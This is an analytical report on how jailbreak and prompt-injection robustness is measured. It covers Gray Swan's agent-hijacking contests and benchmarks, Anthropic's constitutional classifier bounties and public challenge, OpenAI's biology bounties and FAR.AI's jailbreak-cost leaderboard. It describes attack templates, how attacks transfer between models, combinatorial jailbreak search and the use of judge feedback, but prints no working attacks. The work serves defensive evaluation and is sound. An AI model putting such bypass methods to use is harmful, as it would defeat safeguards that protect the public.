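Many of the successes are also near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new. They found that 63 of the successful attacks in their benchmark were small variations on one template, all submitted by a single contestant. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research on the same problem, in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

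### Running old attacks on new models

Gray Swan has turned the successful attacks from both agent contests into benchmarks. For the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the 2025 successes with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. They then ran these attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models.

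These rates are far above the contest's 1.5% to 6.5% per attempt because the benchmark leaves out failed attacks. A score near 100% means at least one of the attacks tried works in almost every scenario, not that most attacks work.

For the hijacking benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successes per combination, or 2,679 in all. They ran them on the 13 original models and two others. The results for five of the 15 show how the contest and the benchmark differ:

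| Model | ASR per attempt in the contest | ASR on the benchmark | Benchmark attacks developed on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 44 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 4.8% | 30% | 211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% | 344 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% | 0 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | not in the contest | 35% | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted these attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because contestants had developed 344 of the attacks against it. But even if all 344 had worked again, it would have failed against about 37% of the others, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate. The benchmark can't measure how Gemini 3 Pro would do against contestants who could adapt to it. Kimi K2 seems to benefit from reasoning, since it scored better with reasoning on even though contestants had developed 211 of the attacks against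 that version.

How well an attack transfers depends strongly on the model it was developed on. The 44 attacks that broke Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks developed on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Opus but worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness, one that many models share, to beat strong safety training. Contestants could also reuse an attack on another model and adjust it, which may make transfer look more common.

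This pattern biases the benchmark in favour of robust models. Vulnerable models supplied most of the attacks because people had broken them more often, and those attacks are the least likely to work on a robust model. If the attacks from each of the 13 source models counted equally, the published transfer rates imply that Opus would have an ASR of at least 4.6% instead of 2.5%. At least half of the attacks developed on Opus succeeded against it, as did more than 10% of those developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two groups would bring the average to 4.6% even if every other attack had failed.

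An attack that breaks a model once doesn't always work on it again. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least 50% of the time, about the same rate as for several weaker models, so a substantial share of the contest's successes may have been partly due to luck. Gray Swan tested each attack only once per model, and Dziemian and colleagues recommend several runs in future.

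A low transfer rate can also come from the test scenario's own defences instead of the model. *CounterSteer* (2026) ran attacks from a public prompt injection challenge on a model that no contestant had targeted, and only 7% worked. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers removed the scenario's two warnings against following injected instructions.

Benchmarks like these also lose their value as developers learn from them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests. Gray Swan planned to keep ART's leaderboard private and update it through new contests. It has published 95 of the hijacking attacks. All of them worked on Qwen, but none worked on the closed models, so they are probably of little use for testing a frontier model.

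Gray Swan also uses contest attacks to train Shade, a program that writes new attacks for each target, so its tests don't become outdated the way a fixed set of attacks can. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Shade tried to hijack a new model in 85 coding and personal-assistant tasks. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Shade had been trained against Claude models.

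### The 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring it, and the prizes total $300,000. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios weekly through November 2. Like the late-2025 contest, this one tests hijacking, so a good result wouldn't show that a model refuses harmful requests from its own users.

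Some of the sponsors develop models that Gray Swan's contests have tested. Anthropic proposed the earlier hijacking contest and commented on its design, OpenAI and Meta were among those that helped with the scenarios, and participating labs received the attacks on their own models. Sponsors can train on such data before the next contest, which could give them an advantage over developers that don't take part. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 agent contest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still came last in the next one. Google may have trained that model too early to use the data.

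Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's Discord community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people engaged. The new Arena has beginner challenges and training certificates, partly to bring in new people.

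A lower success rate in the new contest could therefore mean that the models had improved or that fewer skilled people had attacked them, although the larger prizes might offset any loss of skilled attackers. Gray Swan could help separate these explanations by including an unchanged model from the previous contest under the same settings. If the old model's ASR fell as well, the attackers or the scenarios must have changed.

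The rules require a human participant to direct each AI agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. These rules should limit unattended attacks, but a contestant could presumably still have an AI model draft attacks. If many do, an attempt in 2026 will involve less human work than one in 2025, and success rates per attempt will be hard to compare between the two years.

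Fredrikson also said that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version. If these versions include the vendors' filters, which Gray Swan had asked vendors to turn off in the previous hijacking contest, the filters alone could lower success rates. As of November 3, the day after the last scenarios were due, Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed the contest's launch but no results.

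## One defence tested by bounty hunters, synthetic prompts and a public challenge

By February 2025, Anthropic had tested one kind of defence in three ways, whereas Gray Swan's contests tested many models under one set of rules. The defence is a pair of filters called constitutional classifiers. One filter checks what the user sends, while the other scores the model's response as the model writes it and cuts the response off if the score gets too high (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

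The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that the filters should allow or block. Anthropic had a model without safety training use this list to write harmful and harmless requests and answers to them. Anthropic then translated, reworded and disguised these examples and trained the filters on the results. It can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the filters.

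The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as approaches that reliably get detailed answers to "the vast majority" of harmful queries in a domain. They reason that someone without expertise would need help with many steps of making a weapon, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Each human test applied this definition with its own cut-off.

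All three tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's current safeguards work.

### The invited bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the answers it contained.

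An AI judge scored each response against a checklist of key information drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. A response passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which responses had passed. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports did, though nine passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys.

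One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let participants see some text after the output filter flagged it. Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment, not the classifiers. That is fair for judging whether the method works, but a product with the same bug would have shown an attacker the same text.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty therefore showed how well the filters worked when they were strict enough to make the product much less useful.

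### The synthetic prompts

The automated test used a different system, with smaller, cheaper filters that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic had also expanded the list of harmless content to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the work, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

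Sharma and colleagues also describe a held-out set of 5,681 prompts, built with methods absent from the filters' training data. Depending on which set the 4.4% refers to, between 250 and 440 prompts got through. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

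The 86% depends heavily on Anthropic's decision to keep only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the queries from the invited bounty. On those, a model with ordinary safety training and no filters had an ASR of only about 14%, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. The prototype filters cut that to 0.5%. The two tests used different filters and success rules, but the filters reduced the ASR by a factor of about 20 in the first and 28 in the second, so the relative reduction seems much more stable than the rates themselves.

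Two details of the method could have moved the 4.4% in opposite directions. A response counted as a success if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers, included at least two harmful ones and answered the original question. This looks like a looser standard than the bounty's. Anthropic also set the filters' cut-offs to catch as many of its jailbreak prompts as possible within limits on false alarms. If it used the held-out prompts to set them, the result will be somewhat too favourable.

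### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic decided that one of them, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because some questions required substantial changes to it, and ruled that the other two participants' jailbreaks weren't universal. On the third day, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

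The number of participants, 339, is also the number who passed the first level. The count therefore seems to leave out anyone who tried without passing it, so the 4 winners were probably less than 1.2% (4 in 339) of everyone who tried.

The automatic judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the judge with fixes would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. It regraded submissions from the two people who had stopped at the last level, so these errors probably didn't change the number of winners.

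### Why the results seem to disagree

| | Invited bounty | Synthetic prompts | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prototype | Improved version | Probably the improved version |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Effort | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | 10,000 fixed prompts | 339 people, about 3,700 hours |
| Feedback to attackers | Usually one retry | None | Automatic grading throughout |
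| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report | None | $10,000 and $20,000 for coming first |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | One universal jailbreak |

The synthetic test measured how often single prompts worked, while the two human tests measured whether anyone could find one method that worked on every question. A system that blocks 95% of prompts can still fail a human test, since participants in the public challenge averaged about 80 chats an hour and could learn from each refusal. But it can pass if each prompt that gets through works on only a few questions. Sharma and colleagues found that no single method of altering the synthetic prompts got answers to all ten questions.

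The two human tests involved similar amounts of work, so effort doesn't explain why only the second produced a universal jailbreak. The filters in the public challenge were probably less strict than the prototype's, which refused so much. Participants could also check every response with the automatic judge. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could test an answer only by trying to follow it, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

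Chance may be enough to explain the difference. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge. A programme of 4,720 hours would then find none with probability

*e*^(−4,720/3,700) = 28%.

If the borderline jailbreak counts too, the rate doubles and the probability falls to 8%. The results could therefore have come from two equally strong systems, though whether that looks plausible depends partly on Anthropic's ruling about one contestant.

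### What an all-or-nothing rule leaves out

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap in the protection.

The arithmetic supports him. If a jailbreak succeeds on each of *n* questions independently with probability *q*, it succeeds on all of them with probability *q*^*n*.

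| Chance of passing on each question | All of 5 questions | All of 8 questions | All of 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |

If a challenge requires success on every question, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time on each one would count as a failure in about two out of three attempts at ten questions, but would usually pass if there were only five.

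Real questions also differ in difficulty, so the rule depends on the hardest one. In the invited bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question but only four on the hardest, so at most four could have been universal. Because some reports passed on even the hardest question, the participants together got answers to all ten, at half the unprotected model's detail. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports but don't report a total for several people working together.

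The invited bounty paid for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues published them, but the headline result counted only complete successes. The public challenge awarded prizes only for passing all eight levels, so the two people who passed seven won nothing. 0DIN's reward threshold similarly hides partial successes, but it applies to the quality of a response instead of the number of questions answered.

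There are good arguments for a strict rule. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best partial reports had exploited the judge, for example with very long responses that matched the checklist but weren't much use. They also use a simple model in which a weapons project is a series of steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If a project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the model assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker might find a missing step in a textbook or with a second jailbreak. I expect the strict rule to be a reasonable guide to the risk from a complete novice and a poor one for anybody with some training.

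### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

Anthropic's headline figure for time spent on the invited bounty was "over 3,000 hours", close to the bottom of the estimate's 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' self-reported hours. They warn that this may make the estimate too high.

If *T* hours of work produce no discovery, the highest discovery rate plausible at the 95% level is about 3/*T*. For 4,720 hours, that is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The ends of the interval for hours worked give one per 1,100 or one per 2,500. So even taken at face value, the result is compatible with a few hundred skilled people finding a universal jailbreak within a day or so.

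The calculation also treats every hour as equally productive, which is surely wrong. The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, and a group like that could easily miss a jailbreak that takes one expert 100 hours of continuous work. The participants had chosen to apply, and Anthropic selected from the applicants partly on experience and available time. People who already had a good jailbreak may have preferred to keep it to themselves. Because half the detail was enough for payment, participants had little reason to go further, and Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

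The null result shows that the filters made universal jailbreaks considerably harder to find, though not that none existed. Well-known universal jailbreaks worked on models without the filters, but none appeared among the successful reports. The same people would almost certainly have broken an unfiltered model.

### The later classifiers

A later Anthropic paper counted partial successes in its main result. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that passes on more than five of eight questions, with at least half of an unprotected model's score. They compared four systems:

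- The *last-generation* system has separate input and output filters, like the 2025 designs.
- The *exchange classifier* reads each response together with the request that led to it.
- The *two-stage* system checks everything with a cheap filter and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.
- The *production-grade* system also has two stages, but the first reads the protected model's own internal activity, which costs almost nothing.

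| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Attacks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four universal attacks on the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' estimates. The original bounty found no universal attacks, but that result didn't carry over to a version of the design that was practical enough to use. This version refused only 0.07% of production traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype.

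The broader measure is more informative than the all-or-nothing one, which can't distinguish between the last two systems. But participants found only 14 vulnerabilities in the last-generation and production-grade systems combined. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the split would still be at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The rate also depends on how participants test the system, since someone who sends thousands of automated queries lowers it without making the system any safer.

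Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with the judge's checklists. These changes should have helped attackers. But Anthropic also cut payments for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting the partial successes that the new measure was supposed to count.

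The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts working outside it did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no similar finding for the production-grade system, which faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. By the same formula as before, its clean record is compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, so on hours alone it is weaker evidence than the 2025 bounty. The reduction in overhead is more convincing, since the production-grade filters needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the last-generation filters did and flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

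Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need regular human red teaming alongside synthetic tests. They also found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, as one did in the first bounty.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has kept the all-or-nothing prize. It excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and instead runs private campaigns on particular harms. The first two for biology, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), each offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and no longer listed the second prize. In July 2026, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the campaigns into a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward.

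| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI vets the applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three campaigns the agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, such as answering four questions out of five, but it sets no scale for them.

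None of these announcements gives results for an earlier campaign, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any by late 2026, but it has published other tests of the same safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, a month of work by four private organisations, and several rounds of testing by the UK AISI. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, though it had far more access to the safeguards than a real attacker would. The card's discussion of safeguards doesn't mention the biology bounties.

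Without results, the bounties provide almost no public evidence about the models. Perhaps nobody won, perhaps somebody won and OpenAI fixed the flaw, or perhaps too few people took part to matter. The changes in the terms don't show which of these happened. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed it, or because a stronger model justified a larger one. Halving the number of questions makes the prize easier to win if the questions are as hard as before, but they may not be.

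Whether a company's silence about its results is a bad sign depends on what it usually publishes. If it released 80% of its clean results and 20% of its bad ones, silence would be four times as likely after a bad result as after a clean one. If it never released any results, silence would be equally likely either way and would carry no information. OpenAI's record looks more like the second case, which would mean that the missing results aren't a sign of failure and the bounties aren't evidence in the models' favour.

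Published tests by outsiders provide only part of the missing evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. This result doesn't show how long the model would resist someone trying to win $50,000.

SecureBio's later *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what publishing test details can add. It reports that an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one biology test when OpenAI turned off its separate filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. OpenAI could report its bounties in similar detail, giving the number of active participants, their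 hours and the most questions anyone answered. Anthropic published all of these figures for its first bounty without releasing a working jailbreak.

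## Measuring the cost of a jailbreak in dollars, attempts and hours

OpenAI's bounties set a price for a universal jailbreak, but they don't show how much work it takes to find one. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it estimates an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimates range from about $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

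### How FAR.AI searched

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search built from 67 attack components, most of them adapted from papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The other 44 add context, change the form of the request, or follow up on the model's first answer. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,500 static attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were put together by hand by one experienced red-teamer. Both sets were spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies.

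The 360 goals cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 goals in each. Half of them ask for technical information that is harmful in itself, and the other half state a harmful intent openly. Testing every combination on every goal would have taken more than two million runs for four models, so FAR.AI used three stages:

1. Each combination faces eight goals per domain. It advances in a domain if it succeeds on at least four.
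2. The survivors face 24 different goals in that domain and need at least 12 successes.
3. The remaining combinations face all 72 goals. A combination that succeeds on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

(Elsewhere Timm and colleagues put the cut-off at "greater than 75%", which would mean 55 goals.)

Three automated judges, all running on a small OpenAI model, score each response from 0 to 1. They rate whether it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful if the response scores at least 0.75 on the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third.

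FAR.AI also ran a baseline that many jailbreak studies omit. It put each plain request to each model ten times and counted the request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition alone therefore explains very little of the results that follow.

### What the search found

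| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Reported cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under both searches, but the gap between the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, was smaller under expert search. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search and 1.7 times as many under expert search.

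The expert mostly raised success rates where they were already high. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. That conclusion fits this experiment, but the design made this result likely. The expert had to use the same components as the random search and give each core strategy an equal share, which left little room to find a different kind of weakness. An expert free to invent attacks might produce a different pattern.

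Biology was the exception to the poor results for Grok and Gemini. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either model, and the expert, who had found ten for Grok 4.3, found none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 matched its predecessor or did worse. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He also thinks biology has a clearer line between harmful and legitimate requests than chemistry does.

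### From a search to a price

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 for Grok may be close variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each combination on eight goals, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 goals to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is

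cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* / *W*) × *r*.

- *c* is the average price of one query.
- *s* is the share of combinations that pass the eight-goal screen. The bracket is the average number of queries per combination, since every combination gets eight and the survivors get 95 more.
- *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both tests. *N*/*W* is therefore the average number that the attacker must try.
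- *r* is a correction for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common and rises as they share more components.

For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests and *r* is 2. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 queries per combination, and the expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50.

The 103 goals come from a standard sample-size calculation. That many are enough to give a technique that really works 85% of the time an 80% chance of being confirmed, while one that works exactly 75% of the time has only a 5% chance. Without the screen, the attacker would pay for all 103 queries on every combination, which makes the search several times more expensive:

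| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

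Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in every domain where both have an estimate, and Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of models under every setting they tried. The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24. But in the table, cyber is the most expensive to break of the four domains where Grok could be broken. The $24 probably comes from the simple average, which treats near-duplicates as separate discoveries.

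The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". This seems to be a mistake. The $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

Oddly, the estimated cost also falls as the definition of "universal" gets stricter. Any technique that works on 90% of goals also works on 60%, so finding the former can't really be cheaper than finding one that only meets the lower standard. The estimate falls partly because it includes the cost of proving that a technique is reliable, and a higher cut-off takes fewer queries to confirm. A real attacker with one harmful project might skip the proof and use whatever worked.

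### What zero successes in 1,000 allows

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but its random sample covered just 1,000 of 100 million combinations. If a share *p* of all combinations is universal, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.3%. If the sample is representative, the true share could therefore be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the full space.

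A share of 0.3% also means that an attacker would have to try about 334 random combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one combination gives a lower bound on the average cost of a search, which is the idea behind the $14,200 figure. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker "will have to spend", with 95% confidence, if a jailbreak exists. But the bound applies to the average, and some attackers will spend less. If the share were 0.3%, an attacker with a budget equal to the average cost would succeed 63% of the time, and one with a tenth of that budget would succeed about 10% of the time.

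The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 2,000 combinations and found nothing, the bound would have doubled without any change in the models.

The size of the bound is harder to justify. It is $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the formula includes each model's own price per query. It is also the same with and without the screen, although the screen should make a large difference when almost nothing passes. FAR.AI must have used the same assumption in every case, perhaps that every combination gets the full test.

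Grok's result in biology shows how much this matters. The $58 average implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok across all five domains. If all of that had gone to biology without a success, one could say with 95% confidence that the average cost there is at least a third of it, about $1,200. That bound is far below $14,200. If only a fifth had gone to biology, the bound would be about $240.

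FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" therefore compares numbers from two different methods. The success counts are a better basis for comparison. Zero successes in 1,000 trials is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about three in 1,000, so random combinations are at least 21 times as likely to be universal on Grok as on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least six times as likely on Gemini. The expert's combinations provide much stronger evidence, because by the same rule their 385 and 231 successes imply ratios of at least 128 and 77 for attacks like the ones this expert would choose. So there is very good evidence of a large gap between the two pairs of models, but not for the stronger pair's dollar figure.

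### Successes that the judges missed

To check the automated judges, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses by hand and reviewed every disagreement a second time. The judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The formula for judge error from the first section shows what this does to a technique that really works on 95% of goals:

0.764 × 0.95 + 0.023 × 0.05 = 73%.

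On average, then, a technique this good would fall just short of the 75% cut-off, but it could still pass by luck because the number of successes varies from test to test. If the judges' errors are independent, the technique has about a 96% chance of passing the first stage and would almost never fail the second. At the third stage it has about a 39% chance of reaching 54 successes, or 29% if the cut-off is 55. FAR.AI's method would therefore miss this technique more often than not, almost entirely because of the last stage. A weaker technique could also pass by luck. One that the judges pass 70% of the time in the long run would reach 54 successes about one time in five.

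The judges' error rates differ between domains, so the same 75% cut-off is stricter in some than in others:

| Domain | Real successes missed | Failures wrongly flagged | True success rate needed to score 75% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | impossible (a perfect technique scores 73%) |
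| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | impossible (a perfect technique scores 67%) |

A biological jailbreak that worked every time would have only about an 8% chance of counting as universal, which makes the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini less impressive. That low chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, because if even 100 of the expert's 500 combinations had worked perfectly on Grok in biology, about eight should have counted as universal. Both models' services also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model generated anything, while Gemini's blocked almost none in the other domains.

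These corrections are uncertain. The 33.3% figure for biology comes from 60 real successes, and its 95% interval runs from 23% to 46%. At the lower end, a perfect biological jailbreak would pass about 73% of the time.

A more difficult problem is that the 23.6% miss rate depends on the mix of responses FAR.AI sampled. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose about equal numbers that the judges had passed and failed, which is an efficient way to find errors. In this sample, 28% of the failed responses and 97% of the passed ones were real successes. If those percentages also hold for a strong technique's responses, a technique that scores 75% really works on about 80% of goals. If the miss rate stays constant instead, it works on 98%. The true cut-off could be anywhere in between, and FAR.AI could settle the question by labelling responses from techniques that scored close to 75%.

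Missed successes also weaken the result for the strongest models. If a technique that works on 95% of goals has a 37% chance of getting through all three stages, then finding none in 1,000 trials means the true share of such techniques could be as high as 0.8%, instead of 0.3%. For perfect biological jailbreaks, the limit is almost 4%. These figures are valid only if the judges make the same errors on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as on the weaker models, which nobody has measured. FAR.AI labelled 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and confirmed no successes, so there were none for the judges to miss. Those labels make it unlikely that the judges overlooked many successes on these two models, but they are too few to rule out a rare technique that works well.

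### What the dollar figure leaves out

The prices cover access to the model for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the work of collecting the components, writing the goals or building the judges. Without the judges, an attacker would have to decide whether each answer was any good. FAR.AI compared responses with checklists it had prepared for every goal, but didn't test whether the answers were accurate. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

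The published prices also exclude the expert's time. Choosing combinations by hand made universal jailbreaks far more common, so an expert would spend less on queries. But FAR.AI doesn't report how long the red-teamer took. At an assumed $100 an hour, half an hour of an expert's time would cost almost as much as an average Grok jailbreak found at random.

FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks because they require a search against the live model, which is expensive to repeat for thousands of combinations. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of Grok or Gemini, which static attacks already broke.

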